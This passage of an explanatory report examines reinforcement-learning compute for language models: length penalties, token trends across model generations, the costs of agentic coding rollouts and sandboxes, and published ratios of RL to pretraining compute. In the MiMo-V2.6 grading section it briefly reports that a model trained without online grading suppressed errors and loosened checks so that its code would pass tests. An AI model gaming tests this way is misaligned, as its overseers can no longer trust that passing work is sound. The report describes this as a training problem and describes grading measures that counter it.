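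Another method is to interrupt the model. When a response reaches 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, the training system in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) inserts a phrase saying that time is up, which forces the model to answer. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance in a comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours. The paper also found that runaway response length made RL less efficient and less stable.

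Users supply a commercial reason for restraint, since they pay for the tokens and wait for them. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, heard from users that its SWE-1.7 model explored too much and overthought simple tasks. For its next model, which Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes, it put cost into the reward:

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is the rollout's cost, and $\lambda_e$ is the penalty at effort level $e$. Users choose the effort level, and a single RL run trains the model for all levels. If $\lambda_e$ is 0.05 per dollar, another $2 of work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. At a higher effort level, $\lambda_e$ is smaller, so a smaller improvement is enough.

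On Cognition's coding benchmark, SWE-2 at medium effort scored higher than SWE-1.7 while averaging 53 steps per task, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7. The cost penalty can't explain all of this improvement, because SWE-2 started from a much larger model, Kimi K3, which had already been through a lot of RL.

Training a model at several effort levels can lower or raise the compute used for RL. Low-effort rollouts use less compute, so including them in a single run lowers the average per rollout. But Kimi K3's developer trained a separate specialist for each combination of subject and effort level before merging them, which adds RL runs.

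### MiMo-V2.6's penalty and grader

Xiaomi uses a length penalty that compares each successful rollout with other successful rollouts for the same prompt:

$$\widetilde{R}_i = R_i - X\left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^\star - 1 - \delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

$R_i$ is the original reward and $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens the model generated. The reference length $\ell^\star$ is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the group's successful rollouts. $X$ is the largest possible deduction, $\delta$ is the excess length that goes unpenalized, $s$ is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply it rises. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

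Suppose the reference is 50,000 tokens, with $\delta = 0.2$, $s = 1.2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $X = 0.3$. A successful rollout of 60,000 tokens is 20% over the reference and keeps its full reward. One of 85,000 tokens is 70% over, so it loses 0.15, and any successful rollout of 110,000 tokens or more loses 0.3.

Failed rollouts are exempt, and the penalty applies only if more than a set share of the group succeeded, so the model can write at length on hard problems without being penalized. Once the model solves a problem regularly, the penalty starts to favour its shorter solutions, and the reference can fall as those become more common. According to Xiaomi, the penalty curbed rapid growth in tokens and helped the model generalize.

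Xiaomi found that better grading can restrain length too, even when the grader doesn't score length. For most coding tasks, its grading agent ranks the rollouts that passed the tests by how well each solution suits the problem, avoids unnecessary changes and fits the style of the existing code. The system then moves some positive advantage from the worse solutions to the better ones. If four rollouts pass with an advantage of 0.75 each, and the grader gives two of them half weight, the better two end up with 1.0 and the other two with 0.5, so the total stays at 3.

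To test this online grading, Xiaomi ran RL on coding tasks with the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash, once with the grader and once without.

| | Without online grading | With online grading |
|---|---|---|
| Token length | Grew rapidly | Grew gradually |
| Number of turns | Grew rapidly | Roughly stable |
| Pass rate | Gains hard to sustain | Gains continued through step 52 |

Without grading, more and more rollouts hit the length limit. The model also added speculative code for compatibility, suppressed errors and loosened checks, which could help a solution pass the tests. If the tests check only whether the code works, a small, clean fix earns the same reward as a sprawling one, so training doesn't favor the small one.

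The two runs compared had a batch size of 128 and used the plain average over tokens that Xiaomi dropped for its final run. The effect may have been smaller in the final run, where other measures were already limiting length. Grading also takes compute, which offsets some of the saving from generating fewer tokens.

Length grew despite all these restraints. Over the final run, both MiMo models improved on benchmarks for software engineering, office automation and visual coding, and their token counts generally rose with their scores. Those counts cover agentic tasks, where some of the growth comes from more tool use.

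### Do newer models need fewer tokens for the same task?

The evidence across model generations is more mixed, though reasoning grew longer in one early case. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for developers, reports DeepSeek's figures showing that average reasoning on AIME problems went from about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens with the May 2025 update to R1, as accuracy rose from 70.0% to 87.5%. DeepSeek had also improved its algorithms and used more post-training compute, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

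Other comparisons show token use falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compared the output tokens models needed to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens at high effort. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. The dollar cost fell by only a factor of three, because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. Fewer tokens therefore do not mean a proportional fall in compute, especially if the newer model is larger.

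A study from the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared successive models more systematically. It measured how many output tokens models released between April 2025 and April 2026 used on tasks they could solve. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, those covering cybersecurity, medicine and two kinds of software work. Token use did not change significantly on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

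This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's, because the two studies measured different things. McFadyen and colleagues kept models at high effort, while Epoch AI compared an older model at high effort with a newer one at low effort. A newer model may need far fewer tokens to match an older model's score, yet still use just as many at high effort. McFadyen and colleagues also used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so their study could easily have missed a moderate change.

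*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives figures for models, including two pairs of older and newer ones, on another set of hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Average output tokens | Output tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 40,600 | 573,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 37,100 | 322,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58,900 | 6.66 million |
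| Kimi K3 | 48,400 | 1.82 million |

Average length fell by 9% in the first pair and 18% in the second. Tokens per solved problem fell much more, by 44% and 73%, mostly because the newer models solved more problems. The OpenAI pair is a less reliable measure of progress between generations because "Pro" and "Max" are different product settings.

Chains of thought could probably be shortened further. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which the share of tokens the answer didn't need varied about ninefold and had little relation to model size. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that closed models generally used fewer tokens than open ones for similar tasks, and attributes the difference to efforts by the closed models' developers to reduce costs.

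For a fixed task, chains of thought tend to get longer during an RL run, but from one generation of models to the next they more often get shorter or stay about the same length. The newest models also take on harder tasks, which need more tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used under 7,000 thinking tokens on the simpler problems from a set of mathematics competitions and over 18,000 on the hardest. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. Increasing the token budget on FrontierMath, which includes text the models read, from 1 million to 10 million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

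This shift matters more for RL than for everyday use, because a model learns little from problems it always solves, and developers replace them with harder ones. Suppose half the training problems take 7,000 tokens and half take 18,000, for an average of 12,500. If a better model needs 20% fewer tokens on every problem, but the developer drops the easier half, the average rises to 14,400. Rollouts can therefore keep getting longer during RL even while users see shorter answers to the same questions.

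## How do tools and multi-step tasks add to the cost of a rollout?

A model writes more text when problems are harder. Tools make rollouts even longer because the model also has to read their output. They also need their own machines to run on. In an agentic rollout, the model takes many turns, each time calling a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next.

### One coding task from start to finish

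*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical software task works in RL runs at Amazon. The task includes a description of a bug, the code before the fix, and a set of tests. The training system starts a sandbox, an isolated environment with the right software installed, where the model can run commands without affecting other machines. When the model stops, the system applies the model's changes to the original code in a second, fresh sandbox and runs the tests there to get the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, runs the tests in the first sandbox, so it doesn't need a second.

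Suppose the bug is a date function that rejects 29 February. The token counts below are invented, but the totals are close to those of a real rollout described later.

| Step | Tokens the model writes | Tokens it only reads |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the task | 0 | 2,000 |
| Find and read files | 1,500 | 8,000 |
| Run the tests | 400 | 2,000 |
| Edit the code | 2,500 | 100 |
| Test again, with one failure | 300 | 1,500 |
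| Correct the edit and test again | 2,000 | 400 |
| Submit | 300 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7,000** | **14,000** |

Only the 7,000 tokens the model wrote count toward the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Xiaomi excludes the other tokens, and the training system in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) labels each token so that it can do the same. The model didn't choose the contents of the files or the test output, so there is nothing in them to reinforce.

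The model still has to process those 14,000 tokens before it can write its next action, and training has to run forwards and backwards through them because the written tokens depend on them. At $8N$ FLOP per token, the rollout takes $168{,}000N$ FLOP, or $24N$ for each token that enters the loss. A long chain of thought with a short prompt would take little more than $8N$ per token in the loss. Reading, which engineers call prefill, does take less chip time per token than writing, because the chip can process many tokens at once.

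The share of a rollout that is tool output varies a lot. *Libra* (Chen, Tan et al., 2026) gives figures for a 14-billion-parameter model on software tasks. Tool output made up 59% of a 21,220-token rollout on one task and 14% of a 7,363-token rollout on another. Two more rollouts, in which tool calls kept failing, ran to 46 and 50 calls and reached the limit of about 41,000 tokens. Tool output was only 10% and 19% of those, so most of the extra length was probably the model's own attempts to work out what had gone wrong. *Libra* attributes the extra length to the failed calls. That may be partly right, but a hard task would produce both more failed calls and a longer rollout.

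The closest figure for a larger mix of tasks comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. Xiaomi trained a small model on 77.4 billion tokens of MiMo's work on coding, office, visual and security tasks, and 35% of those tokens counted towards the loss.

### How a growing context multiplies the work

Every new action depends on the whole history of the rollout. Suppose there are $k$ turns and each adds $m$ tokens, counting what the model writes and what it reads. If the system stores its earlier computation in the KV cache, the model processes about $km$ tokens. Without the cache, it reprocesses the full history at every turn:

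$$m + 2m + \dots + km = \frac{mk(k+1)}{2} \approx \frac{mk^2}{2}$$

With 100 turns of 1,500 tokens, that is 150,000 tokens with the cache and about 7.5 million without it, or 50 times as many.

Long rollouts lose part of this saving when the system rebuilds the cache after each parameter update, as Xiaomi's does. The old cache holds values that the model computed with its old parameters, and the updated model would compute different ones.

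Suppose four evenly spaced updates interrupt the 150,000-token rollout. The history averages 75,000 tokens at those points, so reprocessing it after each update adds 300,000 tokens in total. The table below includes $6N$ per token for training on the finished rollout and leaves out attention compute.

| | Tokens processed while producing the rollout | FLOP including training |
|---|---|---|
| Cache kept throughout | 150,000 | $1.2 \text{ million} \times N$ |
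| Cache rebuilt four times | 450,000 | $1.8 \text{ million} \times N$ |
| No cache | 7.5 million | $15.9 \text{ million} \times N$ |

Even with four rebuilds, the cache saves most of the work, but the rollout takes 50% more compute than it would without rebuilds. If updates come at a steady pace, a rollout that is twice as long goes through twice as many updates and has, on average, twice as much history to rebuild at each one, so rebuilding takes four times the compute. Large batches help because the model generates more tokens between updates.

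The system can also lose the cache while a tool is running. The rollout generates nothing during that time, but its cache still takes up GPU memory that other rollouts could use. If the system clears the cache to make room, the model has to reprocess the history when the tool finishes. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) profiled a software engineering workload where cache memory was almost always full, yet the history the model needed was increasingly missing from it. *WAR* (2026) adds that poor placement of requests across GPUs can cause more recomputation. Xiaomi avoids some of this recomputation by moving a rollout's cache to ordinary memory while a tool runs, then back afterwards.

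In practice, caching saves less time than the token counts suggest, because prefill is efficient. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSE* that caching raised throughput by up to 3.4 times when GPUs were scarce. Prefill made up 77% of tokens in one of their workloads and 86% in the other. The tasks were a grid game and simulated household chores, so the figures might be different for coding.

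The same growth affects training if a developer treats every turn as a separate example. When Yu and colleagues did this on a simulated shopping task, training took more than five times as long, but rollout time barely changed.

### Waiting for tools

A tool call can take seconds or longer, and the rollout doesn't need a GPU during that time. Waiting adds no FLOP, but it adds GPU-hours if the chips have nothing else to do. In the workload that Zhang, Li and colleagues profiled, each GPU worker could generate text for 64 rollouts at once. On average it used only 76.5% of that capacity, because a rollout kept its slot while it waited for a tool.

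The usual way to fill idle GPU time is to start more rollouts, so that some generate text while others wait. But each extra rollout needs cache memory, so this can force more recomputation and add FLOP.

Simple commands take little time. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) timed a fixed sequence of 150 actions on four kinds of infrastructure. The sequence took 23.4 seconds on the fastest and 42.5 seconds on the slowest, excluding time for the model and grading. Over a million rollouts, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of infrastructure matters. They also used only one small Python project, and larger ones can take much longer to build and test.

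At Amazon, running tests delayed training more than starting sandboxes did. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 training steps to find what delayed them. Starting sandboxes for rollouts accounted for at most 0.9% of step time, while running the tests accounted for 8–11% when grading used one set of tests and 38% when it used two.

A few slow rollouts can cause much of the delay. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest rollout in a coding workload took over four times as long as the median, and that both token counts and tool times were very uneven. In Chen and colleagues' software tasks, the longest 10% of rollouts took more than half of the total rollout time. They also found that, on one set of hardware, going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens made rollouts take 95 times as long but training only 3.9 times as long. Longer rollouts can therefore raise RL's GPU-hours much faster than its FLOP.

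### Paying for sandboxes

A coding rollout normally keeps its sandbox from start to finish, because the model's edits, installed packages and running programs must persist between turns. The sandbox is idle for most of that time. In the Amazon runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74–91% of the time waiting for the model's next action. In another sample, sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them.

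The number of sandboxes is still large. Over two weeks, 122 training runs at Amazon created 3.1 million of them, more for grading than for the rollouts themselves. Demand also came in bursts. One set of runs averaged 1.8 new sandboxes per second but reached 132 in one second. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it, describes a larger system in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Each environment gets a separate virtual machine, which can include a browser and a desktop, and a single cluster can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines.

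Even so, sandboxes cost little compared with GPUs. Yan and colleagues estimate their cost at 1.7–4.0% of the GPU cost in three sets of runs, based on Amazon's list prices, which work out at about $20 an hour for each Nvidia B200 GPU. If a company paid half as much for its GPUs and the same for its sandboxes, the figure would be 3.4–8%. The runs trained a small model with about 3 billion active parameters. A larger model would need more GPU time per rollout, which would probably lower the percentage.

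Zhang, Li and colleagues report that sandboxes make up more than 60% of non-GPU costs in their production system. Sandbox memory use averaged about 8%. Their system cut environment costs by up to 89% compared with E2B, a widely used sandbox platform, by fitting more sandboxes on each machine and letting those for the same task share identical memory.

Sandboxes run on CPUs, so they add nothing to RL's share of training FLOP or GPU-hours. At the prices above, they also add little to RL's share of spending.

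### Subagents and summaries

A rollout can contain more than one context. The model may give part of the task to a subagent, which works in its own context, or it may replace a long history with a summary and continue from it, a technique called context compaction.

Subagents can add a lot of FLOP without adding much time. If four subagents each process 50,000 tokens in parallel, they add 200,000 tokens to the rollout but only as much time as the slowest one takes. Because their contexts are separate, several may also read the same files.

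Cursor trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries during RL. A rollout can consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries, and on hard tasks the model often summarizes several times. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, so it reinforces summaries that keep the right information as well as the code.

Summaries reduce the compute per token because the model has less history to attend to. On the earlier estimate for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, attention adds about 73% to the FLOP of a single 150,000-token context, but only about 24% if summaries split it into three contexts of 50,000. However, summaries also let a model that can hold only 200,000 tokens at once work through a million, so they could easily increase the total compute per rollout.

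### Graders and failures

Using a model to grade rollouts also adds FLOP. For some of the coding tasks that MiMo-V2.6 usually solves, Xiaomi sends a grading agent into the sandbox after each rollout to assess the code and the model's approach. For office tasks, the grader is a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before RL. Grading accounted for about an eighth of Xiaomi's RL cost, but it causes little waiting because it runs alongside other rollouts. Xiaomi also uses models to check coding tasks before training on them. An agent attempts each task four times, and a second agent reads the attempts to see whether the tests reward the right solutions.

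Failures waste more compute as rollouts get longer, because longer rollouts are more likely to fail and lose more work when they do. If a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, a 20-minute rollout fails about 0.3% of the time and a ten-hour rollout nearly 10%. Cursor saves the state of unfinished long coding rollouts, including the sandbox's memory, because it finds them expensive to replay.

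In one set of 39 Amazon runs, only 69.5% of attempts to start a rollout obtained a sandbox. Incidents in 12 of the runs caused most of the failures, and in the other 27 runs 99.7% of attempts succeeded. The failures did less harm than the overall rate suggests, because a rollout that never starts wastes little GPU time. A faulty test may do more harm, because the whole rollout has already run and the model then learns from the wrong reward. Yan and colleagues tested 500 known correct solutions under different conditions, such as with and without internet access, and 15 of the solutions passed under some conditions and failed under others.

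Replacing rollouts that the model can't learn from can take more compute than either. Gao and colleagues found that in one run the system sometimes generated 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch needed, because it kept replacing the groups it discarded.

### How long rollouts have become

OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden when it released the model in 2024, so the detailed public record of rollout lengths begins with DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. The figures published since then include both averages and limits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that rollouts "can span hundreds of thousands of tokens", without giving an average or a limit.

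| Date | Model | Tokens | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 8,000 | Estimated average around step 8,000 of RL |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 32,768, then 65,536 | Limit during RL |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 update | About 23,000 | Average on AIME problems after training |
| 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 80,000 | Limit during RL |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Hundreds of thousands | Length that some rollouts reach |
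| Late 2026 | MiMo-V2.6 | 110,000–150,000 | Average per rollout during RL |
| Late 2026 | MiMo-V2.6 | 1 million | Context limit during RL |

From R1-Zero to MiMo-V2.6, the average rollout length grew 14- to 19-fold and the length limit about 15-fold, in under two years. The comparison is loose because R1-Zero's figure covers only reasoning and answers, while an agentic rollout also contains tool results, and because the two companies trained on different tasks. Coding made up 68% of MiMo-V2.6's tasks. Many runs still use much shorter rollouts. Most of the runs Yan and colleagues studied in October 2026 allowed 16,384 tokens after the prompt.

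Cursor's models show that developers can discourage waste without ruling out long rollouts. Composer 2 loses reward according to

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+ax)^{1-q}-1}{a(1-q)}$$

where $x$ combines the tokens the model writes, the tool output it reads, and its numbers of tool calls and turns. The constants $a$ and $q$ set how the penalty curves. With $a = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, raising $x$ from 3 to 15 increases the penalty from 2 to 6, so five times the effort costs three times as much reward. An unnecessary tool call therefore matters most on an easy task, and the model can still make hundreds of calls on a hard one.

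Averages also depend heavily on which tasks a developer includes. Xiaomi compared 25 sources of training tasks for MiMo-V2.6 and found that the average number of tokens the model generated per rollout varied 90-fold, while the average duration varied 66-fold. Individual rollouts must vary even more, since these figures compare averages. Xiaomi has to keep more rollouts running from the slow sources, because otherwise rollouts from the quick sources would fill each batch.

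With differences this large, a small change in the mix of tasks can greatly change how much compute RL needs. Suppose every rollout in a run takes 10,000 tokens, and the developer replaces 1% of the rollouts with ones that take 900,000 tokens each. The total number of tokens would nearly double, and the new rollouts would account for 48% of it.

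## How much RL compute have AI companies said they use?

Longer rollouts raise RL's share of training compute only if companies do not cut the number of rollouts to match. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish the length or number of their rollouts. When they describe RL compute, they usually give it as a multiple of an earlier model's, without giving the earlier figure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have published an RL-to-pretraining ratio for any of their reasoning models. xAI came closest to publishing one, in a phrase about Grok 4.

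### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's AIME score against training compute. The score rose by roughly the same amount each time compute grew by the same factor, but OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used.

In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the RL stage was "small for all players". He said spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. Epoch AI, which quotes the essay in a 2025 analysis of reasoning models, could not tell whether the $100,000 and $1 million figures described real models or were illustrations. Amodei was also presumably guessing about companies other than his own.

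Amodei's figures are in dollars, but they can be roughly converted to FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training cost about $6 million for $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At that price, $1 million buys $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest training runs had passed $10^{26}$ FLOP by then, so RL on the scale he described would have been about 0.5% of one of those runs. The true percentage would be lower, since a dollar buys fewer FLOP in RL than in pretraining.

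When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it showed a second chart of AIME scores against training compute, on which the final version of o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. The presenters did not say whether the axis showed RL compute or total training compute. Epoch AI gives two reasons for thinking it showed RL compute. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, which a model with so little total compute almost certainly could not do. Second, if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from barely pretrained models, which would make little sense.

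This is a good argument about what the axis shows, but it doesn't establish the size of o1's RL run. If o1 and o3 share GPT-4o as their base model, as SemiAnalysis claims, we can work out what the tenfold increase would mean for different possible sizes of that run.

| o1's RL compute as a ratio of pretraining | o3's ratio after a tenfold increase | RL share for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
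| 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 200% | 67% |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which scores similarly to o1, used about 20% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If o1 had the same ratio, RL would have taken most of o3's training compute. But DeepSeek and OpenAI may have trained with very different efficiency, and two models can reach the same score with very different amounts of RL. Epoch AI concludes only that RL compute for o1, and most likely for o3, was below the total compute of the largest training runs of the time. GPT-4o's pretraining compute is also unpublished, so RL compute could have been well below that total and still large compared with GPT-4o's pretraining.

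Epoch AI adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company counts compute for reasoning models. The count might cover only the final RL run, or also some of the experiments that led to it.

### What did "pretraining scale" mean for Grok 4?

xAI made the boldest claim about RL compute in July 2025. Its announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), describes using Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". The run used over ten times as much compute as the company had used before. A week after the release, The Information reported the comparison more specifically, as ten times the computing power that xAI had spent on RL for Grok 3.

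xAI did not define "pretraining scale". The phrase could mean that RL used as many GPUs as pretraining, as many GPU-hours, or as many FLOP. The company also credits new infrastructure and algorithms with making its training six times as compute-efficient, again without a definition. If it meant six times as many FLOP from each GPU-hour, then ten times the FLOP would have needed only 1.7 times the GPU-hours.

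One outside estimate, based on xAI's prices, is that Grok 4's RL used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining, or roughly $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP against $3 \times 10^{26}$. xAI charged five times as much for each token Grok 3 and Grok 4 generated as for each token they processed as input. This may reflect how much more chip time generating a token takes. Processing input uses the chips in much the same way as pretraining, while generating tokens is the slow part of RL. If RL therefore ran at a fifth of pretraining's efficiency, and both used equal GPU-hours, RL would have done a fifth of the FLOP.

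On this argument, xAI's phrase is true of GPU-hours and false of FLOP, of which RL would make up only 17%.

The argument probably makes RL look too small, though, because the price gap applies only to generating text. By the simple count, generation takes $2N$ of the $8N$ FLOP per token in RL, and training takes the other $6N$. If generation runs at a fifth of pretraining's efficiency and training runs just as efficiently as pretraining, each RL token takes as much chip time as $16N$ FLOP of pretraining:

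$$5 \times 2N + 6N = 16N$$

Equal GPU-hours would then give RL half as many FLOP as pretraining, or 33% of their combined total. Real RL training is less efficient than this because of long contexts and idle chips, so the answer may lie between the two. Token prices are also a loose guide to costs, since companies set them partly by what customers will pay.

The pretraining figure is also an estimate. It matches what 100,000 H100 chips would do in three months at about 40% utilisation, which is above the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume. At 25%, the pretraining total would be about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The ratio between RL and pretraining compute would stay the same if RL's utilisation were lower by the same factor.

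Newer hardware should narrow the gap between FLOP and GPU-hours, because companies could get more FLOP from each GPU-hour of RL. The argument about Grok 4 concerns eight-chip servers, which had too little memory to hold a very large model and still leave much room for the caches of long rollouts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips with a total of about 13 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.1 terabytes for eight H200s.

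### Google and Alibaba, by outside estimates

Other companies seem to have used much less RL than xAI at around the same time. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch used less than 5% as much compute as pretraining. Google increased the amount for Gemini 3, but SemiAnalysis thought it was still small compared with what other laboratories used. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it estimated that post-training used around 5% as much compute as pretraining.

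These figures are SemiAnalysis's judgements and cover all of post-training, so RL's share of total training compute would be below 5% in both cases. If the figures are roughly right, developers with competing models split their compute very differently in 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of progress at OpenAI to post-training and RL alone, but says Google gained a great deal from scaling up pretraining. Google's low ratio could reflect that choice, or it could result from large pretraining runs, which lower the ratio for any given amount of RL.

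### The 2026 models

Anthropic has disclosed more than its competitors about total training compute in 2026, but not how much of it was RL. McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took under $10^{26}$ FLOP, a figure that includes post-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. RL for those models must therefore have taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it could have been 5% or 80% of the total.

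A model within the limit could also have a very expensive RL stage. If a model took exactly $10^{26}$ FLOP and half of that was RL, then on the chip and price that Denain and Wu assume, RL would cost about $280 million at the midpoint of their main range for RL utilisation, and about $890 million at the midpoint of the lower range in their appendix. So Anthropic could have spent the "hundreds of millions" that Amodei wrote about in 2025 on RL without exceeding $10^{26}$ FLOP.

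The statement does not cover every model. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too. RL's share would be most interesting to know for these models.

Anthropic had a reason to talk about total training compute. As 机器之心 explains, AI laws in California and New York set the threshold for extra safety duties at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to $10^{25}$. No similar rule gives companies a reason to publish how they divide compute between training stages.

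### Clues from pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published another kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of their models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. If a new model is much more capable than the last but has the same loss, the improvement probably came after pretraining.

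Kaplan compares loss with AECI, an index that Anthropic calculates from many capability tests. 机器之心 gives these figures from his charts:

| Models | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.904 for both | 127 to 142.5 |
| o1 to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 142.5 to 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 for both | 130 to 140.5 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.250 to 0.248 | 169.9 to 174.6 |
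| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.248 to 0.237 | 174.6 to 179.4 |

The nearly equal losses for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support SemiAnalysis's claim that they share a base model. They also suggest that most of the improvement in that period came from RL. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained to a lower loss of 0.876, scored 137 on AECI, well below o3.

The comparison is weaker evidence about compute, because other kinds of post-training also leave pretraining loss unchanged, and part of o1's advantage over GPT-4o comes from thinking for longer when it answers. The index also favors Claude, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies also measure loss on different data, so a loss of 0.237 for Claude does not mean that it predicts text better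 than a GPT model with a loss of 0.761.

The Fable models show a change from 2024 and 2025. Their AECI score rose by 4.7 points and then by 4.8, but loss barely changed the first time and fell by 0.011 the second. The first improvement therefore looks like the o1 pattern, with nearly all the gain coming after pretraining. For the second, Anthropic also had a better pretrained model. Nesov infers from curves like these that both companies probably keep pretraining their existing base models between releases.

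If so, extra RL no longer raises RL's share of training compute as directly. When OpenAI built several models on GPT-4o, pretraining compute stayed fixed, so every new RL run raised the ratio of RL to pretraining compute. A company that keeps pretraining has to increase RL compute at least as fast as pretraining compute to keep that ratio from falling.

OpenAI's curve also shows that pretraining has been improving quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) use the 13 models whose losses Pachocki published. They find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Better algorithms or data could explain the change, as could more compute, and Kaplan credits algorithms for most of the recent growth in what models can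 do. The curve therefore doesn't show how much compute OpenAI uses for pretraining.

Kaplan also gives a reason to be cautious about the boundary between pretraining and RL. If companies agreed to limit pretraining, he expects they would apply very heavy RL to smaller, cheaper base models or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Moving next-token prediction would raise a company's reported RL share even if its training stayed the same.

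There appears to be no public figure for RL compute, or equivalent of the loss curves, for the 2026 models from Google, Meta and xAI.

### Cursor's Composer models

The highest published figures come from companies that start with a model another developer pretrained. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, compared five developers in May 2026 and found that only Cursor had published a figure for its RL compute relative to pretraining.

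Cursor released Composer 1.5 in early 2026. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Digital Applied, citing the same announcement, reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

The two figures allow a rough estimate of RL compute for Composer 1. If RL made up nearly all of post-training and had just passed 100% of pretraining compute, it would have been about 5% of pretraining compute for Composer 1. RL would then have gone from a small part of Cursor's total training compute to a majority in one release. In its statement, Cursor did not say how much of post-training was RL or whether "compute" meant FLOP, GPU-hours or money.

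Starting with Composer 2, Cursor's own training compute includes a sizeable stage that is not RL. Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued pretraining it on mostly code before starting RL. Moonshot similarly described the work as "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

### Where the 85% for Composer 2.5 comes from

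Several articles report that about 85% of Composer 2.5's compute came from Cursor and the rest from Kimi K2.5's original training, but they disagree about the source of the figure. Creeta (2026), in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, attributes it to a graphic in Cursor's launch post that assigned this share to additional Composer training and RL. Digital Applied attributes it to an estimate by the education company DataCamp. Creeta's account seems more likely, because Cursor's post has a graphic about Composer 2.5's training right after it names the base model, and Cursor would know the split best.

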